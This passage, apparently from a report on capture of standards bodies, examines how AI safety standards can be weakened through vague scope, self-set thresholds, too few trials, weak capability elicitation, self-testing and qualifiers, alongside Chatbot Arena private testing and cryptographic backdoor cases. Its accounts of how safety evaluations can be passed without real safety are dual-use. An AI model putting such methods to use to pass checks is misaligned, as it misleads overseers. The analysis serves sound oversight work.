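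Congress could also add a supervisor later, but by then companies' testing teams and auditors might have been using the Authority's methods for years. Thomas expects developers who join an early voluntary body to help set norms that will probably persist once the body gains official status. The supervisor would then have to justify changing a standard that the industry already used, even though no public body had approved it.

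## How the wording of an AI safety standard can be weakened

Changing a number, a definition or a qualifier in a safety standard can reduce a developer's work about as much as deleting a requirement, and other committee members can easily overlook the change. A developer that wants less work therefore rarely needs to get a requirement deleted. Nannini and colleagues mention that the European risk management draft alone drew more than 400 requests for reconsideration in early 2026.

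Small edits matter most in seven parts of a text. The wordings in this table are invented.

| Part of the text | Stricter wording | Looser wording | What the edit allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope and definitions | All models, including those used only inside the company | Models on public sale | Internal models escape the standard |
| Risk threshold | At most one failure in 1,000 uses | An acceptable failure rate | The developer decides what is acceptable |
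| Number and choice of tests | 3,000 trials drawn from real use | A representative set of trials | The developer runs too few to find rare failures |
| Effort spent drawing out abilities | Testers use the tools a skilled attacker would have | Testers use ordinary prompts | A dangerous ability stays hidden |
| Who runs the tests | An independent laboratory | The developer or a laboratory | The developer tests itself |
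| Qualifiers | Publish the results | Publish the results as appropriate | The developer publishes nothing |
| Paperwork or results | The system shall meet the threshold | The developer shall document its assessment | A failing system complies |

### Scope and definitions

ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard that large technology companies wanted JTC 21 to use, largely lets each organisation decide what its AI management system covers. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), which adopts the standard unchanged for India, gives the requirements in clause 4.3. An organisation must consider its circumstances and other people's requirements, and write the scope down, but the clause sets no minimum scope. A company could leave out its riskiest product and still seek certification for the rest.

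The European quality management standard, EN 18286, is stricter on this point. According to Nannini and colleagues, clause 4.4.2 of the public enquiry version required a provider to identify every essential requirement of the AI Act that applied to each system.

ISO/IEC 42001 also gives companies room to define risk. A note to clause 6.1.1 lets each company adopt a "vision of risk" that suits its context. Clause 6.1.2 requires the company to identify risks that "aid or prevent achieving its AI objectives" and assess their potential consequences for itself, individuals and society. The standard therefore covers harm to outsiders, but mainly through risks that affect the company's own goals. A separate impact assessment directly examines the effects on people. The company must consider the results, but no clause specifies what it must do in response.

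Other definitions are too broad to test. *Lost in Vagueness*, by Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), examines "robustness", which the AI Act requires of high-risk systems without giving parameters, metrics or thresholds. A technical report that the European committees adopted from ISO and IEC describes robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances, which no system can do. Tamponi and colleagues argue that a usable definition has to specify which aspect of performance must stay stable and which disturbances the system must withstand. Deliberate attacks, for example, matter much more for a self-driving car than for a model that forecasts an epidemic. If the standard specifies neither the aspect of performance nor the disturbances, a developer can choose disturbances that its system already handles well.

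The list of risks in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models has a similar effect. The Dutch organisation ALLAI explains in its *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) that a company has to develop scenarios for every systemic risk it identifies and then analyse that risk, for instance by testing the model. When the third draft took large-scale discrimination off the compulsory list, it therefore also removed the guarantee that companies would develop scenarios for that risk and analyse it.

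### Thresholds and measures

Under clause 6.1.1 of ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation sets its own criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. Its management then approves the remaining risk. If two companies assessed the same system, one could reject it and the other release it, and both would comply.

The code of practice has a similar gap. *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, sets out the relevant measures. Measure 5.1 calls for "appropriate" mitigations that keep systemic risks "acceptable". Under Measure 6.1, each company names the kinds of attacker its security should stop. A company that names only ordinary criminals sets itself an easier goal than one that names foreign intelligence services, although an appendix to the code also lists security mitigations that companies should use.

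Even an exact number can mislead if the developer chooses what to measure. The AI Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" from high-risk systems. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) identifies four choices behind that phrase: the metric, the way to combine several metrics, the test data, and the threshold. It discusses an app said to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, with 99.8% accuracy. If 2 in every 1,000 moles were melanomas, a program that always answered "healthy" would also be 99.8% accurate, but it would miss every cancer.

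Combined metrics can hide the same problem. The guidance in ISO/IEC 42001 mentions the F1 score as a measure that a company might choose and set its own target for. It combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of real cases that the system finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose one system finds 90% of melanomas and 60% of its alarms are correct, while another finds 60% of melanomas and 90% of its alarms are correct. Both have an F1 score of 0.72, so a standard that required only an F1 score of 0.7 would pass both, even though the second system misses four times as many melanomas.

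### The number of tests and the number of attempts

Suppose, again as an illustration, that a system fails once in every 1,000 uses and that a standard requires a test without any failures. If the trials are independent, then

chance of seeing no failure in n trials = 0.999^n

Deleting one zero from the standard, so that it requires 300 trials instead of 3,000, raises the faulty system's chance of passing from about 5% to about 74%.

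The trials also have to differ from each other. Asking three thousand slight variations of one question may reveal little more than asking the question once. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe a related problem with test data. A developer can include the right shares of women and of Black patients and still have too few Black women to measure how well the system works for them.

A developer can also repeat the test. Suppose each private attempt has a 20% chance of passing and the developer reports only the best one. The chance that at least one of five attempts passes is

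1 − 0.8^5 = 0.67, or about 67%

The two weaknesses reinforce each other. The system that fails once in 1,000 uses has a 74% chance of passing the 300-trial test. If its developer can run a fresh version of that test three times, the system has a 98% chance of passing at least once. Even a difficult test can therefore achieve little if the standard doesn't require developers to report every attempt.

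### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Companies do use this freedom on Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking of language models. A visitor to the site enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each competitor's strength from its wins and losses. The method assumes that the results are an unbiased sample. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) argues that private testing breaks this assumption, because the highest of several noisy scores is on average too high.

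"The Leaderboard Illusion" analysed 2 million contests on Chatbot Arena between January 2024 and April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 providers. Before its Llama 4 release, Meta privately tested 27 variants on the main ranking. Google had 10 private variants between January and March 2025, and academic laboratories had none. Companies did not have to publish the scores of variants they chose not to release.

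The researchers entered two identical copies of one model to see how much luck could matter. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

Most of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the ranking, and they say their experience submitting models prompted the study. The paper's simulations are also less reliable than its observations. It reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants in one passage, but about 50 points from testing 20 in another.

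Arena, which operates the ranking, disputed much of this in a published response. It said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could test as many variants as capacity allowed. It pointed out that the error margins of the two identical copies overlapped, so their scores did not show a real difference. It also called the spread of scores in the simulation arbitrary. By its own analysis, a provider that ran 50 tests would gain about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and the gain would shrink towards zero as new votes came in.

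Arena is right about the error margins, but their overlap also supports the critics' argument. If identical models can land 17 points apart by chance, a company that enters many variants can pick a lucky one. Arena had also emphasised that it publishes a score only for the model that a company releases. The software developer Simon Willison replied on his blog that this missed the main issue, since a company could still use the private scores to choose which model to release. Choosing this way is sometimes legitimate, because the variant with the best score may really be the best model.

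It remains unclear how much Meta gained from testing 27 private variants, because Singh and colleagues could not see the variants' scores. The evidence that large companies used private testing heavily is much stronger. The abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* as presented at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, still reports that one provider tested 27 private variants.

Companies also learn from the prompts that visitors send to their models. The researchers estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the ranking's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. When the researchers trained a model on a mix that was 70% Arena data, its win rate on a related test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that this result does not carry over to the ranking itself, because ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge. The result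 is still a warning for safety standards, because their tests may also be fixed and known in advance.

Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit how many variants a provider could test at once, perhaps to three. Arena promised a milder change. If a provider had tested more than 10 models in parallel, the site would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes.

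That remedy needs a steady supply of new votes. If a developer tests a model for safety once before release, no later test will correct a lucky pass, though an accident might expose it. Chatbot Arena measures what people like, not safety, but developers have at least as much reason to select favorable results when a launch depends on a safety test.

### Drawing out a model's abilities

Tests for dangerous abilities have the opposite problem, because the developer hopes the model will do badly. A model may fail to explain how to make a weapon because it can't, or because the testers gave it a poor prompt and too little time. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for the work of bringing out a model's full ability.

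The code of practice is fairly demanding about how companies test for dangerous capabilities. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes the code's Appendix 3.2, which asks for "at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods". Testers must match the effort that potential misusers could manage, and may need to give the model extra computing time, tools or further training. If the drafters had left out the comparison with misusers, a company could have used only simple prompts and reported that it found no dangerous capabilities.

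If a model completes a dangerous task in 20% of attempts, someone who can try five times will succeed at least once about 67% of the time. A company that reports only the first-attempt success rate therefore understates the danger. The Future of Life Institute's comparison of developers' reports includes results based on five attempts, so at least some testing accounts for this.

The code also has a more general exception. Its final safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*) calls for "at least the state of the art, unless" a less advanced method can rule out the systemic risk. This saves pointless work on obviously harmless models, but it could become circular if a company treats a weak test that finds nothing as proof that it doesn't need a stronger one.

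### Who runs the tests

The code's first draft said companies would "ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", as quoted in The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the final text also requires independent evaluators, but a company can do without them if it has shown that the model is as safe as a comparable one, or if it cannot find any after "reasonable efforts".

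Both exceptions have a sensible purpose, since qualified evaluators are scarce and a minor update may not need a new outside test. How much they weaken the rule depends on what counts as "comparable" and "reasonable". A company might offer evaluators a week's work on terms that few would accept, then report that it had tried to hire them.

Evaluators also need enough access to find problems. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report that evaluators' time, information and access to the model are often limited. The code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice, though its appendix gives examples, such as access to the model's internal calculations and to versions with the fewest safety restrictions.

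*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, by Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), shows that developers who assess their own work, even honestly, can pass a system that works poorly for some people. The researchers rebuilt a system that reads emotions from faces for an art installation and assessed it with a catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. Its overall accuracy was 68%, above the 60% minimum, and they concluded that it met the criteria for reliability and fairness, although its accuracy for people over 70 was only 46%. They had found no further training data for that group, and they noted that older people were not the installation's main audience. They disclosed the gap and said that other uses would require a fix. A company with a product to sell could use the same reasoning and disclose less.

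### Qualifiers and exclusions

Many phrases in ISO/IEC 42001 let a company decide how far a duty goes. Clause 6.2 requires the company's AI objectives to be "measurable (if practicable)". Other clauses call for a step "where applicable", or for making a document available "as appropriate".

Standards writers also distinguish "shall", which marks a requirement, from "should", which marks a recommendation. Annex A of the Bureau of Indian Standards text lists controls in "shall" form, but a company can leave one out if it gives a written justification. The detailed guidance in Annex B uses "should", and companies can ignore it without justification. Nannini and colleagues note that ISO/IEC 27090, a forthcoming international text on AI cybersecurity, contains no testable "shall" requirements.

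A standard may use flexible wording for good reasons, not only as a concession to industry. The same management standard has to work for a hospital and for a two-person software firm, and a rigid list would force one of them to do useless work. But a qualifier should still let an outsider challenge the company's decision. For example, "publish the results unless this would help an attacker" lets a critic dispute whether publication would help an attacker, but "publish the results as appropriate" provides no specific condition to dispute.

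### Paperwork in place of results

An outcome requirement sets a result that the system has to achieve. A process requirement requires the company to follow certain steps, such as assessing risks or keeping records. Control A.6.2.4 of ISO/IEC 42001 is a process requirement because it requires the company to "define and document" how it tests a system and specify criteria for using those tests. Under the guidance, the system should then be judged against the company's criteria. If it falls short, the company should "reconsider or manage the deficiencies", which does not necessarily mean keeping the system off the market. The company can also list in advance acceptable reasons for missing a minimum target, such as poor image quality.

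The same preference appears in European texts. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had no key performance indicators, which are numbers meant to show whether a measure works. The drafters sharpened the reporting commitments instead. Under Clause 4.4.3 of the EN 18286 enquiry draft, providers would choose how to comply with each legal requirement. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the European accuracy standard to focus on procedure too, because scientists do not agree on acceptable error rates across so many uses.

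The emotion-recognition project offers evidence for and against process requirements. The original system's records listed an accuracy of about 54%, which looked tolerable for a choice among four emotions. The researchers had to test the rebuilt version to discover a problem that wasn't in the paperwork, which was that its average confidence in its answers was about 27%, barely more than the 25% expected from a blind guess. But working through Fraunhofer's questions also pushed them to investigate and improve the system, and its confidence rose to 79%. A process requirement can lead to a safer product if the people following it want one, but a company that only wants the certificate can produce the same documents without fixing anything.

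### How far the comparison with cryptography holds

Researchers calculated the real strength of the GEA-1 cipher and showed that it fell short of what the advertised key length implied, so the gap was not a matter of opinion. Most AI safety clauses have no comparable benchmark, because experts have not agreed on how to measure safety or how much is enough.

An honest compromise and a planted weakness can therefore look identical. A committee might reduce a test from 3,000 trials to 300 because each trial takes an expert an hour. An engineer could make the same argument while knowing that the employer's system fails about once in 1,000 uses. In a statement on a Future of Life Institute website, the chairs of the code's safety chapter acknowledge "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints. Either the trade-offs or the constraints could have led people acting in good faith to choose a word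 such as "appropriate".

However, the contrast is only partial. Mathematics can reveal a weak cipher, but it rarely proves who weakened it or why, as with Dual EC and GEA-1. Some clauses in AI standards can also be checked exactly. Anyone can calculate what a 300-trial test will miss, and a committee can test its draft on systems with known faults.

The two kinds of weakness also benefit different people. Only someone who knew Dual EC's secret number could exploit it, so there was good reason to conceal the weakness. A loose clause in an AI standard is visible to everyone and helps every developer that wants to do less. Its supporters can defend it openly, so capture is a more likely explanation than subversion. The main thing they might hide is what they know about their own systems.

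Finally, a weak testing clause does no harm if developers test more thoroughly than it requires, whereas a weak cipher exposes everyone who relies on it, however careful they are. The damage from a weak testing clause therefore depends partly on how many developers do only the minimum.

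## Rules on who takes part and who votes

A loose clause gets into a standard only if enough voters accept it or too few participants object. Standards bodies therefore try to prevent capture partly by controlling who votes and who takes part. They cap the share of seats that one interest can hold, make officials stand aside, pay for groups that could not otherwise attend, and let those who lose a decision appeal it.

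### Balance rules in the United States

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits organisations that write standards. It approves their texts as American National Standards if the organisations have followed its *Essential Requirements*. The 2025 edition of these requirements remains in force unchanged (ANSI, 2026).

The requirements contain two rules against vendor dominance and packed votes. The first forbids any single interest, person or organisation from dominating the process to the point that other views don't get a fair hearing. The second limits the share of seats held by each interest category, meaning a group of members with the same kind of stake, such as producers or users. No category should hold more than a third of the seats on a committee writing a safety standard, or a majority on any other committee.

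Suppose a committee of 20 is writing a test for AI systems that screen job applicants, and a text passes with two-thirds of the votes cast:

| Interest category | Members |
|---|---|
| AI developers | 6 |
| Employers that use the systems | 5 |
| General interest, including consultants | 4 |
| Academics | 3 |
| Groups representing applicants | 2 |

A third of 20 is 6.67, so developers can hold at most six seats. If everyone votes, a text needs 14 votes to pass and seven to block, so six developers can do neither alone. If the standard did not count as safety-related, developers could hold 10 seats. They could then block any text and would need only four other votes to pass one. A committee on bias in hiring could argue at length about whether its standard is safety-related, and so which limit applies.

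Now suppose that three of the four general-interest members are consultants whose main clients are AI developers. The developers' side then has nine votes, which is enough to block a text. If seven of the other 11 members miss the ballot, the nine cast 69% of the votes and can pass a text by themselves. This doesn't break the numerical rule, which applies to seats and not to attendance or clients. It might still break the dominance rule, but ANSI requires a test for dominance only if someone affected by the standard alleges it in writing.

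An appeal from 2026 shows how hard such an allegation is to prove. It concerned a training standard for forensic document examiners, who check handwriting and suspected forgeries. An examiner complained that people who had trained full time in recognised laboratories controlled the committee, at the expense of those who had trained part time in private practice. The American Academy of Forensic Sciences (2026), whose standards board runs the committee, replied to ANSI that the largest interest category held only 7 of the 25 votes. It argued that balance depends on a member's stake in the standard, not on training, and that the examiner had no evidence that people with similar training voted together. The academy's own appeal panels had already accepted its position on dominance twice.

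The academy is defending itself, but its account shows how its categories work. Applicants choose their own category, and the application form has never asked how they trained. The academy says it therefore could not have favoured one kind of training, but for the same reason it could not have noticed if one kind had taken over. It also puts government and non-government users in separate categories. Each can hold up to 8 of the 25 seats, so users could hold 16 without breaking the one-third limit. A body that put AI developers, cloud providers and consultants in three categories would likewise let them together hold more than a third of the seats.

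The limit has some effect. In 2025 the academy could not add another non-government user without exceeding it, so it gave a seat to a government user instead. But in 2018 it left a seat empty because nobody had applied as a consumer. ANSI (2025) says that some standards developers pay for consumers to take part. ANSI doesn't require them to, but it has run a fund for this purpose since May 2022.

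Other bodies use different rules, or vaguer ones. Baron, Contreras and Larouche (2021) found in *Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations* that most have a policy on balance but that the term has no generally accepted definition. A claim that a "balanced" committee wrote an AI standard therefore means little unless readers know which categories the committee used and who chose them.

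### Counting people or employers

Everyone takes part in the IETF as an individual, so it has no interest categories whose size it could limit. But an engineer whose salary depends on a product is unlikely to argue against that product, and chairs have no reason under this rule to ask participants who pays them.

The IETF limits how many people can come from one employer only on the committee that selects most of its leaders. The committee has ten volunteers, drawn at random, and no more than two may have the same main employer. This makes it hard for a company to choose the area directors who supervise the working groups, but the groups themselves have no such limit.

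The IEEE, an engineers' association whose committees write the Wi-Fi standards, had to give up individual voting in its 802.20 working group on mobile broadband, where each regular attendee had a vote. Intel and Motorola appealed against the group's conduct, and critics accused its chair of favouring Qualcomm. The IEEE's standards board suspended the group in June 2006 and reorganised it under a new chair. In 2007 the group switched to one vote per organisation, and it finished the standard the next year.

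The IEEE case is better evidence for anti-dominance rules than the forensic case, because the IEEE stopped the work and changed who could vote. However, the complaints came from large companies that had a product at stake and could afford to pursue a complaint. One vote per organisation works only if consultants disclose their clients, because otherwise a company can get extra votes by hiring several small firms.

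### The WTO's six principles

The World Trade Organization's committee on technical barriers to trade agreed six principles for international standards in November 2000. WTO (2017) compiles the committee's decisions. In short, the principles are:

- **Transparency:** bodies should publish their plans and drafts and allow time for comment.
- **Openness:** the relevant bodies of all WTO members should be able to join and take part.
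- **Impartiality and consensus:** the process should not favour particular suppliers, countries or regions.
- **Effectiveness and relevance:** standards should meet real regulatory and market needs.
- **Coherence:** bodies should avoid duplicating each other's work.
- **Development:** bodies should help developing countries to participate.

WTO rules generally require governments to base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. In 2012 the WTO's Appellate Body used the principles to decide a dispute between Mexico and the United States over "dolphin-safe" labels on tuna. It held that the definition Mexico relied on was not an international standard, because new countries could join the agreement behind it only by invitation. So if a closed group of governments writes a standard, WTO rules may not require other countries to base their regulations on it.

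The principles are much weaker against companies. They set no limit on how many votes or experts one supplier may have. Coherence, the principle most relevant to forum shopping, discourages duplicate work but does not require a second body to respect the first one's refusal. Openness can even make packing harder to stop. Several of the countries that joined shortly before the OOXML vote were developing countries, which the principles encourage to take part, so ISO could hardly have turned them away because of when they joined.

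### Standing aside and appealing

A recusal rule requires people to stand aside from decisions in which they have a personal stake. It would have stopped the scheme in *Hydrolevel*, the boiler case. ISO and IEC require committee chairs to act in a purely international capacity, so a chair cannot also represent a country on that committee. This requirement addresses a chair's loyalty to a country but not to an employer.

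In the IETF's ML-KEM dispute, Deirdre Connolly's recusal as chair removed the most obvious conflict of interest, but it left the decision to two colleagues who worked with Connolly regularly. The person with the alleged conflict also tends to decide whether to step aside, as Bernstein found when neither area director did so.

A wider rule that barred everyone with a financial interest from voting would probably do more harm than good. In the committee of 20, it would remove six developers and three consultants. The employers, who also want cheap tests, would then have 5 of the remaining 11 votes. If the rule covered them too, six people would decide, and they might not know which tests are feasible. It makes more sense to apply strict rules to the people who judge consensus, hear appeals or interpret the finished text, and to let other members vote if they disclose who pays them.

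The right of appeal is meant to deal with procedural capture, but its value depends on what people can appeal against. The academy says ANSI appeals cover only whether a committee followed its procedures, so an opponent cannot use one to challenge a weak test that was adopted by the correct procedure. The IETF's rules also let a participant argue that a working group has made a technical choice that seriously endangers the quality of its work.

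Of the appeals described so far, only those over 802.20 led to a major change. But these disputes were unusually bitter, and appeals may help mostly by making chairs more careful beforehand. Appealing also takes time and money, which a company can spare more easily than a volunteer.

### Paid participants without a vote

The EU tries to deal with the cost of attending through Regulation 1025/2012. Article 5 requires CEN, CENELEC and ETSI to "encourage and facilitate" the participation of small businesses, consumers, and environmental and social groups. This duty applies when the three bodies choose new projects, discuss technical questions, take comments on drafts and revise existing standards. The EU also helps to fund a European organisation for each interest: Small Business Standards (SBS), ANEC for consumers, ECOS for the environment and the European Trade Union Confederation for workers.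 Each organisation must have broad support. ANEC, for instance, needs a mandate from national consumer groups in at least two-thirds of the member states.

National bodies have separate duties toward small businesses under Article 6, such as giving them free access to draft standards.

The money has given these groups a presence they would otherwise lack, including on the AI committee. They can propose wording and raise objections, but the national delegations decide the vote. Even after a consumer expert has spent three years arguing for a stricter bias test, its adoption depends on whether enough national committees agree.

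The consumer organisation BEUC wants to strengthen these rights. In *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), it asks for the groups to have a right to chair technical committees and enough public money to do their job, including at ISO and IEC. It also wants publicly funded stakeholder organisations in each country. These might help more than the right to chair committees, because countries decide their votes in national committees, where civil society often has few seats.

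Funding an organisation does not guarantee that it will support a strict standard. Small companies that build AI systems may dislike an expensive test even more than large ones do. SBS could then side with the largest developers against ANEC, although the Regulation treats both SBS and ANEC as under-represented.

### Moving ETSI's decisions to national bodies

Companies do not need to pack a committee if they already have most of the votes. ETSI gives member companies with a larger turnover more votes in many of its decisions. In its 2022 standardisation strategy, the European Commission complained that some multinationals had gained more votes at ETSI than the bodies that represent all interested parties. Later that year, EU legislators required that only national standards bodies make the main decisions on the Commission's requests for standards.

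The amendment removed companies' most direct means of influencing standards that support EU law. It did not change who drafts those standards, and it is hard to say how much it has improved them. A company that used to vote at ETSI can lobby national bodies instead, or join several of them through its branches.

Companies can pack national bodies too, as happened in the Swedish vote on OOXML. A waiting period would be the simplest defence. Many IEEE working groups require people to attend several meetings before they can vote, and a similar rule would have stopped anyone who joined the day before the Swedish vote from taking part in it. But a long attendance requirement favours people whose employers pay for their travel. A fixed membership period, such as six months, with remote attendance allowed, would stop last-minute recruits from voting and be less of a burden on honest newcomers.

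Neither rule would deal with a company that joins seven national committees years in advance. To cover that case, the European committee would have to record each expert's employer and treat the company's seven employees as one source of opposition or support.

### The proposed new regulation

In October 2026 the Commission proposed to replace Regulation 1025/2012. According to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), the Commission expects its changes to cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four. Parliament and the Council still have to examine the proposal.

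The proposal would require European and national bodies to ensure that small businesses, civil society, academics and public authorities can take part effectively. At present, the bodies only have to encourage participation. The new duty would be harder to satisfy if somebody checks the result, but a body could still formally comply by sending out invitations that few people can afford to accept.

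It would also make bodies publish a list of all the stakeholders involved in developing each standard, according to *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026), a summary by the Greek open-source organisation ΕΕΛΛΑΚ. This would meet much of what Corporate Europe Observatory requested for the AI committee. Outsiders could use the list to check for dominance if the final wording requires it to name employers and consultants' clients, rather than just the national bodies that appointed each expert.

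Three other parts of the proposal respond to delay:

1. Standards bodies would have clearer deadlines for the texts that the Commission requests.
2. The Commission could use common specifications as a "targeted fallback".
3. The Commission could turn to standards bodies other than CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, where the need is urgent or highly specialised.

Companies gain less from stalling if the Commission can write the rules itself or give the work to someone else. But the third change could undo part of the 2022 amendment. Many bodies that write software standards have companies as members and no national delegations, so national bodies could not take the key decisions there. Unless the final law sets conditions on voting, a company that has lost its influence over requested standards at ETSI might regain it elsewhere. The Commission would choose the body, which offers some protection, but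 companies could lobby for one that favours them.

The reactions mostly follow each group's interests. Adach, writing for OpenForum Europe, which promotes open technology, welcomes easier access for open-source communities. Before the proposal appeared, Orgalim, which represents European technology manufacturers, had argued that the number of recognised European bodies should stay the same because adding more would dilute industry's contribution.

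In EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), the small-business group SBS and two allied organisations complain that the proposed regulation seems to limit their role to standards that support EU law. That could exclude them from international work, where texts such as ISO/IEC 42001 begin. The proposal would also make standards developed under EU law free to read, and the groups want to be sure that the cost does not come out of support for their experts. They accept that the proposal broadly keeps the existing framework for inclusion. By December, SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) had set out their demands for stronger representation.

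The small-business groups and ΕΕΛΛΑΚ want common specifications to remain a last resort. ΕΕΛΛΑΚ also points out that Omnibus IV, a separate package of legislation, sets out a different procedure for adopting them. *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's trade agency, Kommerskollegium, warned that expanding their use before the wider reform could cause fragmentation and uncertainty. These are reasonable objections to having two sets of rules, but a fallback that the Commission can hardly ever use would put little pressure on a stalling committee.

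### When comments cost almost nothing

Most of these rules assume that participation takes a lot of time and effort. The EU pays for consumer experts because they couldn't otherwise spare the time. A chair can treat a long, well-referenced objection as a sign that somebody cares about the issue, but a language model can now write one in seconds.

Mass-produced comments were a problem even before language models were common. New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments sent to the US Federal Communications Commission about its 2017 internet rules were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies was responsible for about 8.5 million of the fake comments.

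The best evidence on AI policy comes from Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. They collected 13,698 comments on 40 proposed US rules and requests for information related to AI. They kept 2,664 after removing 10,452 short comments (about 80% of them from individuals), other unsuitable files, and near-identical copies from mass campaigns. Among comments of equal length, those from businesses contained less evidence than the others, while universities, governments and civil society cited significantly more research and law.

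This counts against the idea that companies capture regulators by overwhelming them with technical material, at least through public comments alone. The result doesn't show that companies had less influence, because the study measured what people submitted, not what agencies adopted. Tran and colleagues cite earlier work which found that businesses and other well-resourced commenters have a disproportionate effect on final rules. They also excluded mass campaigns, so they did not test the effect of large numbers of comments.

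Their method removes copies that closely resemble each other. Copies will probably become harder to detect, because a language model can word the same objection in a thousand ways and give each version different references. Citations will then be a poor sign of effort or expertise.

Machine-written comments can use up a committee's time, because ISO and IEC committees must respond to every comment on a draft. If each response takes ten minutes, 400 comments take about 67 hours, and 4,000 take about 667 hours, or four months of full-time work for one person. A company that wants to delay a standard would no longer have to pay an engineer for three years to do it. The rules on seats and votes would be less affected, because comments can't create a seat on an ANSI committee or a national vote at ISO.

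The same tools could help people whom the process now leaves out. A small charity could use a model to compare two drafts, find the changed qualifiers and write comments in good technical English. Committees can use models too. Tran and colleagues used one to extract citations from their comments, and it worked fairly well, with F1 scores of 0.81 to 0.86. But a chair has to decide whether an objection is new and whether anyone has answered it, which is much harder than finding a citation.

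The IETF is especially exposed to automated accounts, because anyone with an e-mail address can join a mailing list. Its form of rough consensus should offer some protection, since repeating an objection that has already been answered adds no weight to it. But someone still has to read all the messages to find any new objection. Favouring existing participants and known experts, as the TLS group's chairs did in July 2026, would exclude most automated accounts, but it would also exclude a newcomer who had found a real flaw. Chairs can also hold back messages from disruptive participants, but they used this power against Bernstein, one of the group's best-qualified critics.

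A ban on machine-written text would be hard to enforce and would hurt people who use a model to write in a second language. Committees could instead group comments by argument and answer each argument once, which would remove the benefit of sending a thousand versions of the same argument. They could also require a named person, with a declared employer, to answer follow-up questions about each submission. An honest contributor could do that in an afternoon, but a company that had invented a thousand contributors would have to find a thousand people willing to answer.

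## Open records and published reasons

Seat limits, recusal rules and waiting periods work only if somebody outside the committee can check its records to see whether it followed them. People use "transparency" for four quite different kinds of record, and a body can offer one while withholding the rest.

### Four kinds of transparency

| What the body publishes | What outsiders can learn | A case where outsiders lacked it |
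|---|---|---|
| Drafts and the final text | Whether the standard is weak, and when the weakness entered | The ciphers GEA-1 and TEA1, whose weaknesses stayed hidden for over 20 years |
| Minutes and votes | Who asked for a change and who resisted it | The European committee's dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Authors and who pays them | Whose interests a change may serve | NIST's random-number standard, which mentioned its NSA co-authors only in the acknowledgements |
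| Reasons for each choice | Whether the committee had a good answer to its critics | The points P and Q in Dual EC |

Suppose a committee cuts a required safety test from 3,000 trials to 300, as in the earlier example. Anyone who compares the drafts can see the cut. The minutes would show who proposed it, and a declaration of interests would show that this person consults for a developer. But an outsider would still need the committee's reasons to judge whether the cut was wrong.

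A published standard may still be hard to study if readers have to pay for it. Edward Felten, one of the experts in the 2014 review by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, complained that NIST's digital signature standard relied on material from other standards that readers had to buy. NIST also approved a method for encrypting stored data by citing an IEEE standard. A version of that standard was free during NIST's comment period, but researchers later had to pay for it.

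### Verifiable constants

Dual EC was suspect because nobody outside the NSA knew where P and Q came from. Cryptographers try to prevent such doubts with verifiable constants, which means deriving a standard's fixed numbers by a public recipe so that the designer can't simply pick numbers that hide a weakness. A common recipe has three steps:

1. Choose a starting value, called a seed, and publish it.
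2. Put the seed through a hash function, which turns any input into a number that nobody can predict without doing the calculation.
3. Use the result if it passes the public tests for known weaknesses. Otherwise start again with another seed.

The NSA generated some of the elliptic curves in NIST's signature standard this way, and NIST confirmed that the published seeds produce them. But the NSA chose the seeds, and NIST could not say how many the agency had tried. If the NSA secretly knew how to break a small share of curves, it could have kept trying seeds until one produced such a curve.

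Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2014), in *How to manipulate curve standards*, a satirical paper addressed to a saboteur, estimate the work involved. They found that about 1 in 111 random curves passes the usual public tests. If one in a million of the passing curves is secretly weak, then

seeds to try, on average = 1,000,000 × 111 = 111 million

The same researchers, calling themselves the BADA55 Research Team, showed that such a search is practical. In about two days on 41 graphics processors, they found curves that pass the public tests and follow the hash recipe, yet have a coefficient beginning with "BADA55EC" in hexadecimal (base 16). The chance of this by accident is about one in 4.3 billion. The string is harmless, but it stands in for a weakness that only the designer knows about.

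A stricter recipe takes the seed from a famous number such as π, so the designer can't choose the seed freely. But the designer still chooses the recipe, including whether to use π or the square root of 2, and which hash function to apply. Six such decisions, each with ten respectable options, give a million possible recipes, and the designer can publish whichever one produces a weak curve. Bernstein, Chou and colleagues think the criteria behind the Brainpool curves, a set published in 2005, would similarly let an attacker target a one-in-a-million weakness.

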